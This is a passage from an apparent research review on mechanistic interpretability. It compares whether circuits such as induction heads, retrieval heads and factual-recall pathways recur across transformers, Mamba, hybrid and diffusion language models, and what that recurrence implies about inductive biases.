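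*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), a third study, shows the same shift in a three-name version of the Mary-and-John task. In one prompt, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to an office together, and the next sentence begins "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to". The answer is "Lucas", and Mamba-370M gets about 96% of such prompts right.

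Layer 39 of 48 is a bottleneck for this task. The researchers first blocked every layer from moving prompt-specific information between positions, then unblocked one layer at a time until accuracy reached about 90%. Every minimal set of unblocked layers included layers 39 and 15. In layer 39, the convolution moves each name one position forward before the name enters the state, and the layer's useful output goes to the last position of the prompt.

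Ensign and Garriga-Alonso could also change the model's answer by editing the input to the layer-39 state. When they subtracted one name's average activation there and added another's, the model switched to the intended name more than 95% of the time. Averages from the first three name positions were interchangeable, but they did not work well in place of averages from the two later mentions. So by layer 39 the model represents the later mentions differently from the first three. The difference might come from detecting repeated names, as duplicate-token heads do in GPT-2 small, or from which sentence the name is in. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso left the earlier layers for future work, so it is not yet known whether Mamba finds the answer by suppressing repeated names.

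Factual recall allows a closer comparison. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, applied activation patching to 400 facts in Mamba-2.8b and repeated the experiments on Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size. They corrupted each prompt by swapping the subject, for example "Michael Jordan" for "Pelé", and restored activations one place at a time. In both models, the important places were the subject's last token in the early and middle layers and the prompt's last token in the later layers.

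The order of events in Mamba also resembles the three-stage account of recall in transformers. Blocking information from the relation words lowered the probability of the answer most in the early-middle layers, by up to half. Blocking information from the subject also lowered it much later, in layers 43–48. This test is less precise than blocking attention, because it cuts a token off from all later positions instead of only the last one.

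The components inside the layers have different effects in Pythia and Mamba. In Pythia, MLP outputs matter at the subject but not at the end of the prompt, while in Mamba no component has a strong effect only at the subject. Like attention, the output of Mamba's state update has its main effect at the end of the prompt. Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a linear function can approximate how the models get from a subject to its property. An approximation built from five examples recovered more than half of the facts for 10 of 26 relations in Mamba and 11 in Pythia.

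*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharp contrast between the architectures, but its experiment cannot establish one. The researchers disturbed selected groups of activations and measured perplexity on factual prompts, where higher perplexity means worse prediction. They report an increase of 394.1% for Mamba-130M and a much smaller change for GPT-2 small. Their table shows that figure for only one of nine relations, and the average is about 198%. The two models were also trained on different text. The selection covered 668 of Mamba's 768 groups, so the disturbance may have damaged far more than stored facts.

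### Retrieval in larger models and hybrids

State space models often do worse than transformers when they have to find something in a long prompt. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) studies this with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam answered with a letter. In Llama-3.1-8B, an attention head called the gather head summarises each answer option at its last token, a line break. In the next layer, an aggregate head attends from the end of the prompt to these summaries and favours the right one. In a cut-down version of the model, ablating either head lowered accuracy from 66% to about 25%, no better than guessing.

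The parallel updates in a state space model can be written as attention-like tables, so the researchers could look for the same roles in Falcon-Mamba-7B and Llamba-8B. They restricted the suspected heads to the positions that a gather or aggregate head should use. Both models could still do the task, but they needed more heads than the cut-down Llama, and these heads picked out positions less sharply. The cut-down Llama needed one aggregate head to keep 98% of its score, Llamba needed two to keep 95%, and Falcon-Mamba needed four to keep 86%.

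Falcon-Mamba is better evidence for recurrence than Llamba. Llamba is weak evidence because its developers trained it to imitate Llama-3.1-8B, and its gather and aggregate heads are in the same two layers as Llama's.

These results seem to contradict the direct retrieval that Arora and colleagues found in Mamba. Bick and colleagues attribute the difference to shallow models and artificial tasks. The convolution may also explain part of it, since Mamba learned the two-layer arrangement in the Treecall experiment when it could not rely on a convolution. In ordinary text, related items are often too far apart for a short convolution to connect them.

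Hybrid models combine state space layers with a few attention layers, so researchers can see which kind of layer performs a function when both are available. Zamba2-7B has one attention layer for every six Mamba-2 layers. When Bick and colleagues stopped nine of its attention heads from aggregating, MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while accuracy on tests of general knowledge stayed at about 70%. They had picked these heads for their importance to MMLU and left the state space layers intact, so the result shows that the model needs attention for aggregation but doesn't rule out a contribution from other layers.

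Another experiment started from a state space copy of Llama-3.1-8B, in which each layer imitated the matching Llama layer. The copy scored only 33% on MMLU. Putting back the original layer 17 raised this to 50%, and putting back just two of that layer's attention heads did equally well.

*Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) uses this finding to build hybrids. The method keeps the attention heads that gather and aggregate and replaces the others with state space components. The resulting models had far fewer attention heads than earlier hybrids and performed about as well. A small number of state space heads still affected retrieval, so it was not confined to the attention heads.

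### Diffusion and mixture-of-experts models

Diffusion language models learn to fill in masked tokens, and they generate text by filling in masks over several rounds. Many are transformers whose attention runs in both directions, so comparing them with ordinary language models tests whether a circuit depends on processing text from left to right.

Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, trained small attention-only models of both kinds using the same architecture and training text. They measured induction by how much a repeated passage raises the log probability of the right token. In the diffusion models, the first layer had one main previous-token head and one main next-token head. Four or five heads in the second layer used their output to find the matching passage and copy the missing token. All six diffusion models analysed in detail had heads in these roles, although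 the head numbers varied.

In two-layer models, the circuit worked about equally well whether the passage to copy came earlier (4.13 nats) or later (4.07 nats). The diffusion models scored 2.23 with only the left neighbours visible, well below the 3.46 of ordinary models, and 4.39 with both sides visible.

Catruna and Radoi wrote prompts to separate the two halves of the circuit. In these prompts, the left neighbour supported one answer and the right neighbour supported another, and the models gave the two answers nearly equal probability. Ablating the previous-token head shifted the prediction towards the right neighbour's answer, and ablating the next-token head shifted it towards the left neighbour's. The familiar induction circuit therefore recurs in these models, along with a mirrored version that uses the right neighbour.

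Developers can also convert an ordinary model into a diffusion model by training it further. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared two such pairs, Qwen2.5-7B with Dream-7B and LLaMA-2-7B with DiffuLLaMA-7B. They took the 1,000 connections with the highest EAP-IG scores in each model. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for the Qwen pair and the second for the LLaMA pair:

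| Task | Jaccard index of connections | Change in average layer |
|---|---|---|
| Mary-and-John | 0.19, 0.09 | +2.9, +1.6 |
| Greater-Than | 0.29, 0.05 | −4.3, −5.6 |
| Combining numbers to reach a target | 0.01, 0.03 | −11.7, −11.8 |
| Filling in a missing phrase | 0.23, 0.02 | −9.9, −9.2 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion preserves more of the original computation on the first two tasks, which a model can solve from the preceding text alone. The changes in depth support this better than the overlaps do. For the Qwen pair, the circuits overlapped more on filling in a phrase than on the Mary-and-John task, even though the computation for filling in a phrase moved almost ten layers earlier. Overlaps this low are hard to interpret without knowing how much repeated extractions from one model overlap. Still, ordinary fine-tuning strengthened an existing circuit for entity tracking,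 and the contrast with conversion suggests that starting from the same weights does not guarantee the same circuit.

There is less evidence about mixture-of-experts models. In Xu's comparison on the Mary-and-John task, OLMoE depended on different heads from OLMo and Pythia, but the models also differed in ways other than their use of experts. Experts replace the MLP blocks and leave attention unchanged, so factual recall and Greater-Than, which rely heavily on MLP blocks, would be more informative tests.

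### What recurs for each type

| Functional type | Operation | Roles and wiring | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | Recurs in Mamba and diffusion models | The same two steps, but Mamba pairs the tokens one position later and can do both steps in one layer | A convolution replaces the previous-token head in Mamba; diffusion models add a next-token head |
| Retrieval from the context | Recurs in state space and hybrid models | Gather, then aggregate | A few strong heads in transformers, more and weaker ones in state space models; attention heads aggregate in hybrids |
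| Choosing the name that is not repeated | Recurs in Mamba and converted diffusion models | Mostly untraced | One bottleneck layer in Mamba; little overlap after conversion |
| Factual recall | Recurs in Mamba | The same two places in the prompt, in a similar order | Mamba has no part that acts mainly at the subject, as MLP blocks do |
| Greater-than | Recurs in converted diffusion models | Untraced | Overlap varies widely between the two pairs |

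The evidence that different architectures share wiring is strongest for induction, where studies of small models and of a trained language model agree on the details. For retrieval, the evidence comes largely from Falcon-Mamba, the only pure state space model in the comparison that was not trained to imitate a transformer. None of these studies looked for copy suppression, word translation or succession outside ordinary transformers, so a catalogue should list those types as untested in other architectures.

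## What recurrence shows about inductive biases

Induction circuits form in transformers trained from different seeds and, in modified forms, in Mamba and diffusion models. Concluding from this that language models are biased towards induction requires evidence that other solutions would have fitted the training data equally well and that the models could have learned them.

### Four rival explanations

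A circuit can recur even if the models have no inductive bias toward it. The task may have only one efficient solution, which any competent learner would find. The architecture may be unable to express any other solution. The models may have been trained on the same data, as Pythia models of every size were, and that data may favour the circuit. The methods for extracting and comparing circuits may also favour finding it, because researchers mostly look for circuits they already know and matching procedures raise the measured similarity of unrelated circuits.

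The explanation that a circuit recurs because it is a simple solution is the hardest to separate from an inductive bias. If no other solution fits the data, a bias cannot affect which one the network learns. If other solutions fit but need larger weights or more components, then learning the simpler one is itself a bias towards simplicity. All neural networks might share that bias, in which case comparing architectures would not reveal it.

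It helps to state the target as a probability:

P(mechanism | data, architecture, optimiser)

The probability that a mechanism recurs is the share of random seeds that would produce it with everything else fixed. Small samples estimate it poorly. If five out of five refits contain a circuit, the true probability could still be as low as 55% (the lower limit at 95% confidence). Fifty out of fifty would raise that limit to 94%.

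### A two-by-two design

Even a probability close to 1 doesn't identify the cause, so researchers have to vary the conditions. A simple design trains two architectures on each of two datasets, with several seeds per combination. In the invented results below, each number is how many of ten refits contain the circuit:

| Transformer, text A | Transformer, text B | Mamba, text A | Mamba, text B | Explanation supported |
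|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | One cheap solution, a bias common to both architectures, or the extraction method |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | The data |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | The architecture, through a limit or a bias |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Data and architecture together |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Several solutions within reach, with the seed deciding |

The models have to do the task about equally well, or a count of zero may only mean that training failed. To check the extraction method, researchers can apply it to untrained models and to models known to use another mechanism. To distinguish an architectural limit from a bias, they can try to build the missing circuit by hand. If they succeed but training never produces the circuit, an architectural limit doesn't explain its absence. Repeating the experiment with a second optimiser would test how the probability depends on the optimiser.

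Arora and colleagues came close to this design with their recall experiments, which covered several architectures and two tasks. The results for transformers and for Mamba with its short convolutions fit the architecture row. But the experiments did not use several seeds per setting, so they cannot show how often each mechanism forms.

### What one layer can express

Expressivity is the easiest explanation to test by proof. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, considered a one-layer transformer with h heads, vectors of m numbers and p bits of precision. They showed that it can perform induction on every sequence of n tokens only if

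h · m · p ≥ c · n

for some constant c. The proof turns the transformer into a way of sending messages. Alice has k random bits, f₁ to fₖ, and Bob wants to know the one at position i. Alice doesn't know i and only she can send a message, so she must send at least k bits. Now suppose the two of them write the sequence

e₁ f₁ e₂ f₂ … eₖ fₖ ?

Bob supplies the e's, setting eᵢ to "?" and the rest to 0. The last token is also "?", so induction should return the token after the earlier "?", which is fᵢ.

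In a one-layer transformer, each head's output at the last position is a weighted average over the tokens. The weight on one of Alice's tokens depends only on that token, its position and the final "?". Alice can therefore work out her part of the average, and how much weight it carries, without knowing what Bob wrote. She sends these numbers, which take roughly m · p bits per head, and Bob completes the calculation. If the transformer always answers correctly, Bob can use this message to recover any of the k bits. The message must therefore contain at least k bits, so h · m · p must grow in proportion to the sequence length.

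This argument does not apply to two-layer transformers, because after the first layer the vector at each f can already contain information about the e before it. Two layers need only a fixed number of heads and dimensions, with precision that grows as the logarithm of n. The fact that small transformers perform induction in two steps is therefore weak evidence of an inductive bias, since a small enough model cannot do it in one.

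The theorem does not rule out induction in a single layer of ordinary width, such as one from GPT-2 small. That layer has 12 heads that each write 64 independent numbers. At 16 bits of precision, Alice's message could hold about 12,000 bits, and she would need to send only about 500 for a 1,024-token text. But one-layer transformers failed at induction in the experiments of Olsson and colleagues and of Arora and colleagues, so a one-layer solution may be possible in principle but hard to learn.

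A better construction can also remove an apparent limit on what transformers can represent. Earlier work had argued that shallow transformers need more heads when the next token depends on more of the preceding ones. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proved that two-layer transformers can represent induction for dependencies of any fixed length.

### Data that reward looking back

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) designed a task with two solutions that give the same answers during training. The model saw eight handwritten characters with their labels, then had to label a ninth. It could memorise the labels in its weights, because each class of character kept the same label throughout training, or it could find a matching character in the context. To see which solution it had learned, the researchers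 tested it on new classes with randomly assigned labels, which it could only get from the context.

In the main experiments, some training sequences were "bursty", meaning that the class the model was asked about appeared three times among the eight examples. Models learned to use the context more when more of the sequences were bursty, and when the number of classes rose from 100 to 1,600, which made each class rarer. Giving each class several possible labels also increased their use of context. Natural language has similar properties, since a rare name often appears several times in one text and a word can have several meanings.

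When all classes were equally common, models used the context but did not memorise the classes. The researchers then made each class's frequency proportional to 1/rankᵅ, so a higher α made the common classes more dominant. At α = 1, roughly the value for words in natural languages, models memorised the most common classes and still used the context for new ones. A higher α weakened their use of the context.

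Chan and colleagues also trained two kinds of recurrent network, matched to the transformer in depth and number of parameters, on data that had led the transformer to use the context. The recurrent networks never did better than chance on the new classes. Together with the results from transformers trained on unsuitable data, this result covers three of the four combinations in the design above and supports the row in which data and architecture both matter. It doesn't show whether the recurrent networks couldn't represent the solution or could represent it but failed to learn it. The study also measured behaviour without tracing circuits.

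Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, followed the circuit as it formed in a two-layer transformer trained on a simpler version of the task. They fixed some steps of the computation at ideal values throughout training and watched how quickly the model learned the rest. Three parts have to form: one that passes on the previous token, one that matches the query to an earlier example, and one that copies the label to the output. The model learned each part smoothly when the other two were fixed, but learning all three together produced a long plateau followed by a sudden improvement. More classes delayed the matching part, and more labels delayed the copying part.

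Their experiments also suggest why roles recur in different heads. Any of the eight heads in the second layer could learn the task when the others were switched off, and the one that learned fastest alone became the strongest when all eight trained together. In this setting, the data and architecture were enough to produce the role, and the random initialization helped determine which head filled it.

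### When two mechanisms compete

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, 2026) give the most direct evidence that the same architecture can learn different circuits. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K Markov chains. Each chain is a table that gives, for each of ten states, the probability of every possible next state. A model can predict well in two ways. It can use an induction head to estimate the probabilities from the sequence, which works for any chain, or it can identify which of the K chains produced the sequence and use the table for that chain stored in its weights.

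With few chains, the models learned to recognise them. Above about 94 chains, they formed an induction head first. Close to this boundary, Gibson and colleagues trained 64 models with different seeds. Some formed an induction head early, while others had not formed one after 50,000 training steps. Here the probability of forming an induction head was clearly between 0 and 1, and a study with only two or three training runs could easily have reported that the mechanism always recurs or that it never does.

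Slowing the part of training that builds the induction head, without changing what the model could compute, roughly doubled the number of chains needed for one to form. When the number of chains was between the old boundary and the new one, the same architecture and data therefore led to different circuits depending on whether this part of training was slowed. This is good evidence that the optimiser's path can determine which mechanism forms. In this case, the circuit that improved predictions sooner held back the other.

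A different limit applied at about 7,000 chains, where the model seemed to run out of capacity to store them. Between the two limits, the induction head formed but the memorising circuit eventually replaced it, so whether the induction head "recurs" depends on when in training researchers look for it.

Gibson and colleagues also found that a transformer could generalise to new chains without an induction head. A model with about 100 dimensions in its residual stream could do this even when they forced its second layer to spread its attention evenly. A claim that training is biased towards induction heads requires such an alternative. However, their main models had only 64 dimensions, so they may have used induction heads partly because the alternative did not fit.

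In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026) used a task that models can't solve by memorising. The model reads a series of random vectors, then one that correlates with a single earlier vector, and must predict a value based on the vector that came right after the earlier one. Among GPT-2-style and Llama-style transformers with 2 to 32 layers, every model that solved the task had previous-token and induction heads. State space models and other models without attention did much worse with similar resources.

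The researchers also analysed a simplified attention model in which many settings of the weights could have fitted the training data. They proved, under explicit technical conditions, that when training succeeds, gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights in the direction that best separates the correct match from the alternatives, so attention becomes concentrated on one position. This is an inductive bias in the strict sense, but it concerns how sharply a matching circuit selects its target, not whether a language model uses induction or something else.

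### A shared order of learning

Models may also resemble one another because they learn the same things in the same order. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, trained a Pythia-type transformer, Mamba and the modern recurrent network RWKV, with six seeds each. All 18 models had 130 to 169 million parameters and were trained on the same text in the same order. The researchers saved 73 checkpoints of each model and compared the log probabilities the models assigned to words in tens of thousands of new sentences.

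The models first predicted words according to how common they are. They then came to resemble n-gram models, which predict a word from the previous n − 1 words, and n increased over training. From step 80 of 4,000, the log probabilities of any two models at the same step had a correlation of at least 0.93, even across architectures. Pythia models trained on another dataset went through the same phases, as did versions of GPT-2.

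Some of this agreement is unsurprising. At the point in training where word frequency mattered most, frequency, 5-gram probability and similarity in meaning to the context together explained 86–98% of the variation in a model's predictions. Any two models that follow word frequency so closely will agree. Later, these heuristics explained less, but the correlation between models stayed high, so the models must have shared more than these heuristics.

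Michaelov and colleagues suggest that next-word prediction may be the main cause, and perhaps the decisive one. Their results favour the task and data over architecture as the explanation, at least for small models early in training. But the results concern behaviour, and different circuits could produce the same predictions.

*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) treats a similar order of learning as a simplicity bias and tests it on Pythia with text generated from n-gram models. Frequency could also explain the order, because simple patterns are often the most frequent ones and so affect more training examples. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) build a theory on frequency in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposing that prediction depends on many separate skills, or "quanta", which a model either has or lacks. If models learn the most frequently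 used skills first, a larger model learns the same skills as a smaller one, plus some that are used less often.

The theory also accounts for the smooth improvement of larger models. Suppose the k-th skill is needed on a share of examples

pₖ ∝ k^−(α+1)

and each skill reduces the loss by the same amount on the examples that need it. After learning n skills, the loss that remains to be removed is the sum of the later terms, which is roughly proportional to n^−α. If each skill takes a fixed number of parameters, this loss falls as the same power of model size.

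On an artificial dataset of 500 subtasks, networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. The pattern was noisier when the researchers varied the number of parameters, possibly because the random initialization influenced which skills a network learned. In the Pythia models, predictions of most words improved at several model sizes instead of one, so predicting a typical word seems to depend on many skills.

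If the theory is right, circuits from a small model should recur in larger ones because the ranking of skills comes from the data. This would also explain why heads form at similar times across Pythia sizes. But the theory describes only which skills a model has, not how it performs them. It also treats those skills as a list that only grows, so it can't account for the induction heads that Gibson and colleagues saw form and then be replaced by memorisation.

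### The platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the broadest case for convergence. It proposes that neural networks trained on different data, even on images instead of text, are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. It gives three reasons. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks narrows the choice. Larger models are more likely to be able to reach the best representation. Deep networks favour simple solutions, perhaps more strongly as they grow.

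To measure convergence, Huh and colleagues gave captions to language models and the matching pictures to vision models, then compared each example's ten nearest neighbours in the two models. Better language models scored higher on agreement with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16, where 1 would be complete agreement. With about 1,000 examples, chance gives about 0.01, so the agreement is real but small. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. They also point out that researchers' preferences and the available hardware push models towards similar designs, which could produce convergence that doesn't come from a shared reality.

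The main objection concerns measurement. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that many similarity scores rise with a model's width even for unrelated data. Deeper models also get higher scores because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which caption belonged to which picture and repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. They then rescaled each score s as

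calibrated score = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

where τ is the score that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed. For linear CKA, a global measure, the correlation between similarity and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For shared nearest neighbours it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which examples are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

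In response, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that relations between examples match locally and, after calibration, globally too. The global match is generally better in larger models, while agreement on exact distances is much weaker. The two papers agree about distances but disagree about whether the shared structure is only local.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that, among language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, untrained models were more similar to each other (CKA of 0.864) than trained ones were (0.612). It attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and data, and finds convergence mostly in the layers that process the input rather than in those that lead to a decision. Comparing circuits with those in untrained models would also be a useful check, since training can't explain a resemblance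 that existed before it began.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says researchers disagree about what models converge to. Even a strong form of the convergence hypothesis would not determine how models' circuits are wired.

### What failures to recur teach

A single failure to recur can rule out explanations that many successes could not. If two models do a task equally well, and an extraction method that passes its checks shows that one reliably lacks the circuit, then the task has more than one solution. If the models also share an architecture, that architecture permits more than one solution.

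Differences between seeds are especially useful for identifying inductive biases. In the toy networks of Chughtai and colleagues, retraining produced one circuit more often than another of the same size, even though the other performed better for the same total weight. Neither the task nor the architecture's limits explain this preference, so it is better evidence of a bias than perfect recurrence would have been. Many attention heads were also more stable when trained with AdamW, which suggests that the optimiser has an effect.

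Failures to recur across model families are much harder to interpret. Xu found that Pythia and OLMo depended on different heads, but the models differed in training text and recipe as well as seed. Any of these could have caused the difference in heads.

### What the data allow one to say about size

Model size is difficult to study because it combines several variables. At a fixed width, a model can have many narrow heads or a few wide ones, and *Performance–Efficiency Tradeoffs in Transformers* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this choice affects performance. On a task that required adding up the previous four tokens, 32 heads of 8 dimensions worked best at a width of 256. Larger models can also score higher on similarity for the reasons Gröger and colleagues describe, so researchers need to calibrate a rising score before treating it as convergence.

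The theories also make different predictions. Huh and colleagues expect larger models to converge because they can reach the best solution. But Gibson and colleagues found that the number of chains a simplified network could memorise rose roughly exponentially with the width of one internal vector, up to about 100 dimensions. A larger model trained on the same data could therefore lose an induction head that a smaller one keeps.

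Michaelov and colleagues found that by the end of training, larger models relied less on word frequency and more on longer sequences of words. Size did not affect timing consistently: larger Pythia models generally went through the phases earlier, but the larger of two GPT-2 models went through them later.

Current data support the claim that a model's size changes how much a mechanism contributes, but not the claim that larger models have a stronger bias towards shared circuits. Testing the second claim would require models of several sizes with the same proportions, at least two training texts, and enough seeds at each size to estimate how often a given circuit forms.
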